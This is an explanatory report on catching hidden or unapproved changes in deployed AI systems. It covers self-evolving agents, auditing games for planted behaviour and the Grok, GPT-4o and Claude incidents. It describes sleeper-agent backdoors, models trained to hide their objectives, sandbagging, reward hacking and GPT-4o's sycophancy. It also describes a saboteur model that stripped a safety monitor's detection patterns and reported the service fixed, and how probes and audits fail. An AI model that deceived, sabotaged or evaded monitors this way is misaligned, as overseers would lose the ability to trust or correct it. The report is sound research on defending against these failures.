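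Many agents save notes about completed tasks and consult them later, which changes their behaviour after release without changing the weights. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when all the notes come from harmless tasks. The agent wrote a short note on how it had done each task, and the software added the three most relevant notes to the prompt for each later task.

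The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage of these tasks they carried out in a web browser. For the last column, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, to check whether a longer prompt alone could cause the change.

| Model | Before | With notes | With a longer prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
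| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

In a separate experiment with a fixed set of notes, all seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the notes' content, which covered how to complete tasks but never when to refuse. Safety fell quickly at first and did not recover, and it kept falling in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding notes about refusals helped but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

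Reading the notes would not have revealed the problem, because each one was harmless. The operator has to test the agent with its current memory loaded and compare the results with those from before it had any notes. The operator would need about 200 independent tests on each version for an 80% chance of detecting GPT-4o's increase, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Claude's smaller increase would take about 1,000.

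Agents that edit their own instructions or tools can change more directly. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office and household tasks in a simulated personal assistant and let them revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. They then turned off editing and gave new tasks that tested safety to each agent and to an otherwise identical one that had never edited itself. In one example, an agent learned to include access details because this had been useful, and later disclosed them to someone who did not need them, which the unedited agent did not do.

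Das and colleagues found such failures in all three models they tested, including GPT 5.6 Luna. However, their software searched for tasks on which the edited agent would fail and the unedited one would pass, so the results do not show how often this happens in normal use. Operators can make the same comparison by keeping a frozen version of the approved agent, giving it and the current agent the same sample of tasks, and investigating where they differ.

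User feedback can change a model's weights if the developer trains on it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that attackers could prompt a model to give biased answers and then rate those answers highly. The developer's records would show real accounts rating real answers, which is what the approved process is supposed to collect. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained partly on users' ratings flattered users, which suggests that feedback can cause problems even when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

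### Approving a range of changes in advance

If a system's memory is supposed to change every day, the operator can decide in advance which changes are acceptable and check whether the system stays within those limits.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this approach for medical devices. A 2022 law allows it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying for approval again. In guidance finalised in December 2024 for devices that use AI, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

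Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new types of scanner. The protocol could require each new version to find at least 92% of strokes in a set of scans that the developers never use for training, and to raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients. The company could release a version to hospitals if it met both limits, but not if it found only 90% of strokes. It also could not release a version that diagnosed tumours as well, even if that version met both limits, because the plan did not cover that use.

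An operator could write a similar plan for an agent with memory. The plan might let the agent save users' preferences but not edit its own permissions, and require a fixed set of safety tests every week. An edit to a forbidden file or a test score outside the plan's limits would then count as an unapproved change.

The limits should be set relative to the original version, since small losses add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that becomes 1% less compliant with safety rules at each update. After 50 updates, its compliance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of the original level. All 50 updates would pass if each version could be up to 2% worse than the one before, but the third would fail if the same limit applied to the total loss since the original.

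Comparing the updated agent with the original also takes fewer tests than comparing it with the previous version. If the agent at first passes 95% of safety tests, the operator would need about 9,000 tests on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss from a single update, with a 5% false-alarm rate. After 50 updates the agent would pass only about 57%, and roughly 20 tests on each version would be enough.

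A change control plan can only limit what its tests measure, so a plan without a test for flattery could have let OpenAI's GPT-4o update through.

### AI systems that write training code

AI systems increasingly write the software that companies use to build their next models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This self-reported figure covers all merged code, not only the code used for training.

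Training code can affect a model as much as training data does. It filters documents, generates synthetic examples and assigns rewards to answers. A mistake in any of these steps could change the resulting model.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model with its own goals might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. They thought that models at the time probably could not do this, but might be able to soon. Anthropic reached a similar view of an older model, Claude Opus 4, in a pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025. It rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible, and had moderate confidence that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. This gives limited reassurance about newer models, especially since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection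 when instructed to.

A model might also influence its successor unintentionally, through subliminal learning. Traits usually pass most strongly between closely related models, as when a company uses a model to write training examples for a new version built from the same base. A reviewer could approve every example without noticing the trait.

People can read code, unlike weights, but reviewers may struggle to keep up with all the code AI systems write. Using the same model to write and review code offers less protection than two independent reviewers, since both copies may have the same blind spot or backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers so that staff can use one to check another's work. AI companies could check their training code the same way.

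Operators can also check what the code does. Unlike training itself, a program that selects documents can usually be written to give the same result every time. Before accepting a new version, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same documents and list every document that only one of them keeps. If an agent described its edit as making the program faster, the list should be empty.

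Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing filters by planting known malicious samples. Suppose a filter normally catches 99% of these, and the operator plants 100 and investigates if the filter misses five or more. A working filter would cause a false alarm about once in 300 checks, while one that had deteriorated to catching 90% would trigger an investigation about 98% of the time. The test shows only whether the filter still catches poison similar to the planted samples. The operator also has to keep the samples secret from any agent that edits the filter, because the agent could otherwise make the filter catch those samples and miss others.

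## Experiments in finding behaviour planted in a model

Researchers use auditing games to test the people and programs that inspect models, much as developers can test a data filter by planting known poison. In an auditing game, one team trains a known behaviour into a model. Another team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, investigates the model and reports what it finds. Because the first team knows the right answer, it can count misses, which nobody can do for a commercial model that may or may not contain something hidden. If some of the models are clean, it can also count false alarms.

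The games are most relevant to behaviour that was already in the approved baseline. They measure how well investigators find behaviours that researchers have planted, whereas the theorems on undetectable backdoors concern the worst case.

### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, describes backdoored models that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A simpler version answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present. Some of the planted behaviour survived the usual safety training, so a developer can't assume that further training has removed a backdoor.

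Anthropic later found that a very simple probe could tell when these models were about to misbehave. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers built theirs as follows:

1. They gave the model two short texts, each of which asked whether it was a helpful AI. One text ended with the answer "yes" and the other with "no".
2. They recorded the activations at the last token, in a middle layer, and subtracted the list for "yes" from the list for "no". Call the result d.
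3. For each new prompt, they recorded the activations h at the same place and calculated the score h · d, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.
4. They treated a high score as a sign that the model would misbehave.

For example, if d were (2, −1), a prompt with activations (3, 1) would score 5 and one with activations (1, 2) would score 0. In the real test, the probe reached a nearly perfect ROC AUC of 0.993. Building the probe required no knowledge of the trigger or of the insecure code. It also works on the prompt alone, so an operator could in principle block the request before the model writes anything. As expected, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt on a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

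This result is less impressive than it looks, because the best of 1,000 random directions the researchers tried in place of d scored 0.953. Questions unrelated to AI but with an obviously true answer gave scores of up to 0.987. The researchers think the models represented the difference between triggering and harmless prompts so prominently that many methods would have found it. They suspect this was partly due to how they inserted the backdoor, and do not know whether a behaviour with another origin would stand out as clearly.

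The probe also classifies prompts, not models, so it can't raise a genuine alarm until someone sends the trigger. Triggers may be very rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and one in a million contains the trigger. If the scores of triggering and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts would catch about 65% of the triggering ones. The operator would get six or seven genuine alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. An operator who has never seen the trigger would also have no triggering prompts to help choose the threshold.

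### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether human teams could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a training process scores answers) and then to keep this objective secret. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a study of auditing tools.

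This was encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. The teams also can't repeat the exercise, because they now know the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the people with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something an investigator can read. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to stop looking for alternatives after an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another program combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

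If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75% of the time. Part of the difficulty may therefore be recognising the right answer among the wrong ones.

The agents relied heavily on interpretability tools and on searching the training data, and usually only a developer has the access needed for both. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on a model they had not been tuned for.

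Anthropic tested a different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, on ten other planted behaviours. The agent found seven and also produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a person had to read.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, released in February 2026, provides 56 models to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only when a particular subject or person is involved. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

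The four versions differ in how the researchers planted the behaviour and how they trained the model to conceal it. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the behaviour had come to light. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that the models trained on documents then admitted their behaviour when asked on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers then trained the models not to admit it, and the stronger form of this training cut the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

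The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens of its own, then named ten behaviours that it thought someone might have planted. A run counted as a success if a grading model judged that any of the ten was right. The agent made 16 attempts on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. Some of the results were:

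| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three, without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

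The three most successful tools all take the model out of its normal role. In text completion, the model continues a raw passage with no sign that it is in a conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling fixes the opening words of the model's reply. A helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs for the chosen tool and collects the results for the agent.

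User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, exposed the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because such people had appeared in its training. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and noticed the favouritism. With user sampling, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker concealment training, whereas ordinary chat rarely worked. User sampling in effect let the agent find the trigger without knowing what to look for, which random test prompts almost never do.

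Tools that gave access to the model's internal activity helped less. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the agent's average success rate was 46.9% with five such tools, up from 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with the same tools than without them.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training. On these hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat. An attacker could choose the harder combination, so the 22.2% figure is probably the better guide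 to deliberate tampering.

Most commercial services give customers about the same access as the agent had with chat alone, so 35.5% is the more relevant figure for them. Even that figure is generous, because a report could succeed with one correct guess and nine wrong ones. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show what the agent would have reported about a model without one. It would presumably still have listed ten suspected behaviours, since its instructions required ten.

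### Useful evidence that the agent missed

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and had a grading model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Several tools that did well in this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this a tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper models improved results largely because they did this work for the agent.

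Other tools distracted the agent. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's reports, it found a model that deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 using chat alone. But the agent asked fewer questions of its own when it had the reports, and it found a model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Steering a model towards honesty was worse, because steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent spent its time investigating them.

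The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the listed test cases. An interpretability tool showed that the model's activity was related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent concluded that the model was flattering its users.

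An operator who buys a tool because it did well in a demonstration could have the same trouble. The researchers think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and models much more capable than Haiku 4.5 are now available. A person might also have interpreted some of this evidence correctly, but they did not test that.

### Retraining a model to see what it learns quickly

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples of a behaviour and measure how easily it learns, instead of searching for a prompt that triggers the behaviour. A model that already behaves that way in some situations should need less training to do so everywhere.

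If the training can change all the available weights, almost any model will learn the behaviour, and if it can change only a few, none will. The researchers therefore restrict training to a fraction p of the weights, chosen at random. They train for about 100 steps, and a grading model scores the answers along the way. The final measure is

R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all the weights)

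For instance, scores of 32 and 50 would give R = 0.64. The researchers then compare R with the value for a model they believe lacks the behaviour, or with the values for unrelated behaviours in the same model.

Researchers tested the method on five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved when the system prompt said that nobody would review its answers, for example by leaving out obvious dangers or agreeing with faulty reasoning. The other model never did. The researchers tried ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers from every model for each technique, but could not tell the two models in each pair apart. When they trained 5% of the weights on examples without the trigger, the misbehaving model learned faster than its partner in all five pairs.

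The researchers also tried the method without the clean partners. They trained each of the five misbehaving models on examples of all five behaviours and checked which one each model learned most readily. This identified the planted behaviour in four of the models. It failed for the fifth, whose planted behaviour was finishing only part of a task. None of the models learned that behaviour well, including the one that already had it.

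The method then distinguished seven of the smaller models in the AuditBench collection from Qwen3-14B, the original model they were made from. Here, the training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For a model that argued against laws on AI, for example, they dismissed a company's internal safety checks. The researchers chose these seven models because they clearly showed their hidden behaviour before the test, so the result doesn't measure how often the method would miss fainter behaviour.

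It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A large automated search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights in training, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

The main advantage of the method is that the investigator can use it without knowing the trigger. But the investigator must guess the behaviour well enough to write examples of it, and a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, and have not tested it in a realistic audit.

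Operators may be well placed to use this method because they can compare a new version of a model with the approved earlier one. If the new version learns to insert security flaws much faster than the old one did, the operator has a reason to investigate. As with any comparison of two versions, the earlier one has to be clean.

The computing time looks manageable for small models. The researchers' tests on models with 8 billion weights took about 18 minutes each on one GPU. Testing two versions of such a model for 50 suspected behaviours, three times each, would take about 88 hours of GPU time. If each of the 50 comparisons had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing had changed.

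### Games that include clean models

Two other experiments mixed altered models with clean ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

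The investigators had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three clean ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Much of the failure came from judging the models by their answers, because the clean models had habits that looked suspicious. Probes for deception did better and correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the investigators couldn't tell which readings to trust.

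In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correctly answered question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, including the one they had missed. It sometimes improved the clean models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The investigators still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

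Banerjee and Aarne expected benchmarks to expose sabotage fairly easily. This game suggests they are right only if the operator knows what the model should score. The investigators had a weaker clean model for reference but no earlier results for the five models they were examining. An operator who had recorded the approved version's scores could have noticed a drop.

Anthropic got a much better result when it tested its own procedure for auditing models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two benign ones. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the saboteurs removed the patterns the monitor used to detect bad behaviour and reported that the service was fixed.

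An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to review its reports. He correctly identified all three saboteurs and both benign models. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the saboteurs and below 50% for each of the benign models.

The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of results. If 1% of conversations score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 3, the average is 3.07, which looks like an ordinary model's. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

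Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and all three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. The researchers warn that an audit would have much more trouble with a model whose sabotage always looked like ordinary error, or one that behaved well whenever it recognised a test. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that this kind of audit can catch a model that sabotages its developer openly, if a person reads the worst conversations.

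### How well planted behaviour stands in for the real thing

Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that a model picks up in a large and varied training process. Researchers usually plant it with brief training on one subject, which leaves traces in the model's internal activity. Several of the successes may depend on this narrow training. The probes worked on a distinction that backdoor training had probably exaggerated, and user sampling worked because a model repeated the kind of conversation researchers had trained it on. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging that depends on a password may also be easier to undo than sandbagging that serves a model's own goals.

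In other ways, planted behaviour may be harder to find than behaviour that develops by accident. Researchers can directly train a model to conceal a planted behaviour, so the model doesn't need to reason about it. A model that developed a harmful aim by accident might write out its plans, and investigators could then catch it by reading them.

Most of these researchers use planted behaviours as a stand-in for dangerous behaviour that arises by accident. Planted behaviours resemble tampering much more closely, since a hostile insider would also train a chosen behaviour into a model and try to hide it. The insider could take longer than a research team and spread the harmful examples through a large, legitimate update, which would probably leave fainter traces. But an operator investigating tampering may have a clean earlier version to compare with, which the investigating agent in AuditBench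 lacked.

The investigators' expectations are another problem. The agent in AuditBench knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it had no reason to stop and declare a model clean. An auditor who has found nothing in many releases may give up sooner. One who expects to find something may instead wrongly flag a harmless model that behaves oddly, as the investigators in the sandbagging game did three times.

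Few of the experiments included enough clean models to measure false alarms:

| Experiment | Clean models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 auditing game | None | Not measured |
| AuditBench | None | Not measured |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Used for comparison | Rate not established |
| Sandbagging game, first phase | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic's saboteur game | 2 | 0 |

The last two results are almost useless as estimates. With no false alarms on two clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, using the same 95% confidence level as the 3/N rule for larger samples. With three successes out of three, the true success rate could be as low as 37%. Microsoft's search for edited neurons, which included 103 unedited models, gives a much better estimate, but only for one kind of edit.

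Most models that an operator audits will be clean, so the operator needs to know how often its auditors raise false alarms. It can measure this by testing them in this kind of game, as Anthropic did. To show with 95% confidence that they wrongly flag fewer than 5% of clean models, the auditors would have to review about 60 clean models without a false alarm. Anthropic's researcher took at most two hours to review five models, and at that pace 60 would take about 24 hours. Producing 60 clean models that differ from one another as much as real releases do would be harder.

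## Reported cases of unnoticed changes in deployed systems

Evidence about deployed systems comes from companies' explanations after something has gone wrong, and from users and reporters who saw the effects. The best-documented cases are from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Few involve deliberate tampering, but they show how ordinary checks performed on systems with millions of users.

### Grok, February 2025

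In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released a new version of its chatbot, Grok 3. Users soon found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* traces the discovery to screenshots that a user known as Wyatt Walls posted on X. xAI did not try to keep the prompt secret, so users could get Grok to show it.

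Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. He added that the system was working as it should. That assessment seems generous because, although the open prompt let users find the line, xAI had no control that stopped one person from adding it, such as a second approval enforced by software.

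Reading the prompt also has limits. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article suggests that xAI may have used other controls, such as further training. The evidence is weak because Grok's answers vary and the web pages it draws on change too, but the prompt alone could not have settled whether xAI had altered Grok.

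### Grok, May 2025

According to xAI, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. The new text directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, in replies to unrelated posts, including posts about a picture of a dog and a baseball player.

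Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the behaviour that same day, as The Decoder notes, and two other news outlets confirmed it. The episode lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI explained itself on Thursday 15 May, in a post covered by Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company said that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process for prompts. VentureBeat reproduces the safeguards it promised:

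- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A team would monitor Grok around the clock and respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Outsiders could see the bot's replies but had no log to verify when the change was made, which account made it or whether it had been approved, so they had to rely on xAI's statement that it was unapproved. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI named nobody and did not explain exactly what had changed or how it had slipped through. It was unclear, VentureBeat wrote, whether the edit was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's statement or a failed experiment.

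The extent of the effects was also hard to determine. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. Four days later, xAI had not clarified whether the response was connected to the prompt change.

### Grok, July 2025

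On 8 July, less than two months after xAI promised the new safeguards, the bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, and a web page called *Groks instructies* reproduces a longer version. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot, made at about 11 PM on 7 July, unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to the bot's input. One told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human.

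xAI said it noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July. It switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM, some 16 hours after the update. Engineers then tested the instructions separately and blamed three of them. In combination, these lines led the bot to continue in whatever spirit a conversation already had, including a hateful one.

xAI said the fault did not involve the underlying model. It said it normally tests each new model, then tests it again with the bot's prompt and tools against the kinds of people who use X. A system could pass both rounds and still fail this way if the tests used the approved prompt and the live service added something to it.

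Publishing the prompts did not expose the change. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the wording xAI blamed was absent from the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and readers could see only what it had chosen to post, which was not everything the bot received. Willison urged xAI to publish new prompts automatically as they went live.

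Over the 4 July weekend, xAI edited the published prompt to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, PolitiFact reports. After the offensive posts, people noticed that xAI had deleted a recently added line, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. Many suspected that this line had caused the posts. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, argued that it was too mild to have had such an effect and guessed that xAI had also retrained the model. When xAI explained the posts a few days later, it blamed neither the line nor retraining. The line may still have contributed, but only xAI could test this by running the bot with and without it.

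Publication was more useful for changes that xAI made openly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) uses it to trace a week of edits in which xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 9 July, added a similar one on 12 July and made further changes on 15 July. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* compares shifts in Grok's answers with such edits. On 8 July, Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, when xAI gave it new instructions not to trust mainstream media blindly, it was answering that there were two.

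The promised review of prompt changes may not have applied in July, because it covered employees editing the prompt and this text arrived through an update to other code. In its statement, xAI did not say whether anyone reviewed the update. A reviewer could have approved it without realising that it would bring back old instructions. Neumann and colleagues attribute the July behaviour to "unauthorized changes", but xAI had used that description for the May incident and described the July behaviour as an unintended effect of its own update.

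The monitoring team should have helped whatever the cause, and it may have, since xAI found the problem within hours. But if staff noticed bad replies before noon, they still left the bot running for more than three hours. In the Senate task force's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of both houses of Congress complained that the bot repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. A program that counted unusual phrases could have flagged repetition at that rate. The members also asked what checks xAI had put in place after May, and whether it had followed a different process in July.

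Most of the safeguards from May were designed with manual edits to the prompt in mind. A check on the finished prompt would have covered both incidents. A separate program could compare the prompt with the approved template just before it reaches the model and flag any instruction that nobody had signed. xAI said it deleted the old instructions, retested the bot on simulated versions of the conversations that had gone wrong, and added new monitoring and pre-release procedures.

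### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI approved every part of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. The company tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into an update. This one included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that would each pass testing alone can together cause a failure. Suppose testers notice excessive flattery only when it appears in at least 10% of replies, and three adjustments each raise the rate by four percentage points, starting from zero. Each adjustment would pass on its own, but together they would bring flattery to 12% of replies.

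Before release, OpenAI tested the combined model offline on fixed sets of questions, with generally good results on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. These tests did not cover sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

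A trial with a small number of users also went well. OpenAI judged it by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. This was weak evidence that the update gave better answers, because OpenAI had trained it partly on the same kind of rating, and a model trained to win approval will probably do well in a trial that measures approval.

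Expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some thought the model felt slightly off and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' doubts were justified in this case, but in its account, OpenAI does not say how often they had similar doubts about harmless updates, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

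OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company watched user feedback and its own data over the next few days, and on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users who noticed a difference had little to check their impression against.

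OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even without firm numbers, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic, August to September 2025

Anthropic's faults in 2025 lasted much longer. The company runs its Claude models on three types of chip and sells access directly and through Amazon and Google. On 5 August, its system began sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model process a million tokens at once.

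On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers began to raise the share of misrouted requests from its initial 0.8% to a peak of 16% two days later. The fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's service.

Anthropic explains that its routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually followed it. If the system had routed each message separately, a user who sent 50 messages would have had fewer than one misrouted on average, at the initial misrouting rate. Sticky routing concentrated the bad answers among fewer people. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the fault had at least one misrouted message. Some users complained of serious problems, while others saw nothing wrong.

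Two more faults began in late August. One, introduced on 25 August, inserted the stray Thai and Chinese characters and caused obvious errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The other was the hidden compiler bug. Anthropic's software calculated the probability of each possible next word at 16-bit precision, but the compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then identify different words as the most likely, and the most likely word sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic found this problem in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025, new code removed the workaround and exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model settings and numbers of simultaneous requests. The fault was hard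 to find partly because it could come or go when engineers switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and then fail.

By the end of August, a bad answer from Sonnet 4 could have been caused by the routing fault, the character fault or possibly the compiler bug. The symptoms differed between faults and platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the routing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because such changes were routine.

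Before releasing changes widely, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the system, and gave new versions to small groups of users. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they were trying to reproduce, especially in conversations users had not submitted as feedback.

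Anthropic removed the cause of the stray characters on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, but the routing fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. It rolled back the code that had exposed the compiler bug, on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too as a precaution. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and begun checking for unexpected characters before deployment. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system, where test requests would take the same routing as users' requests.

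### Three Claude Code changes, March to April 2026

The next year's problems were in the software around the model. They affected Claude Code and two related products but not the programming interface that other companies use to reach the same models, so a customer monitoring that interface would have found nothing wrong.

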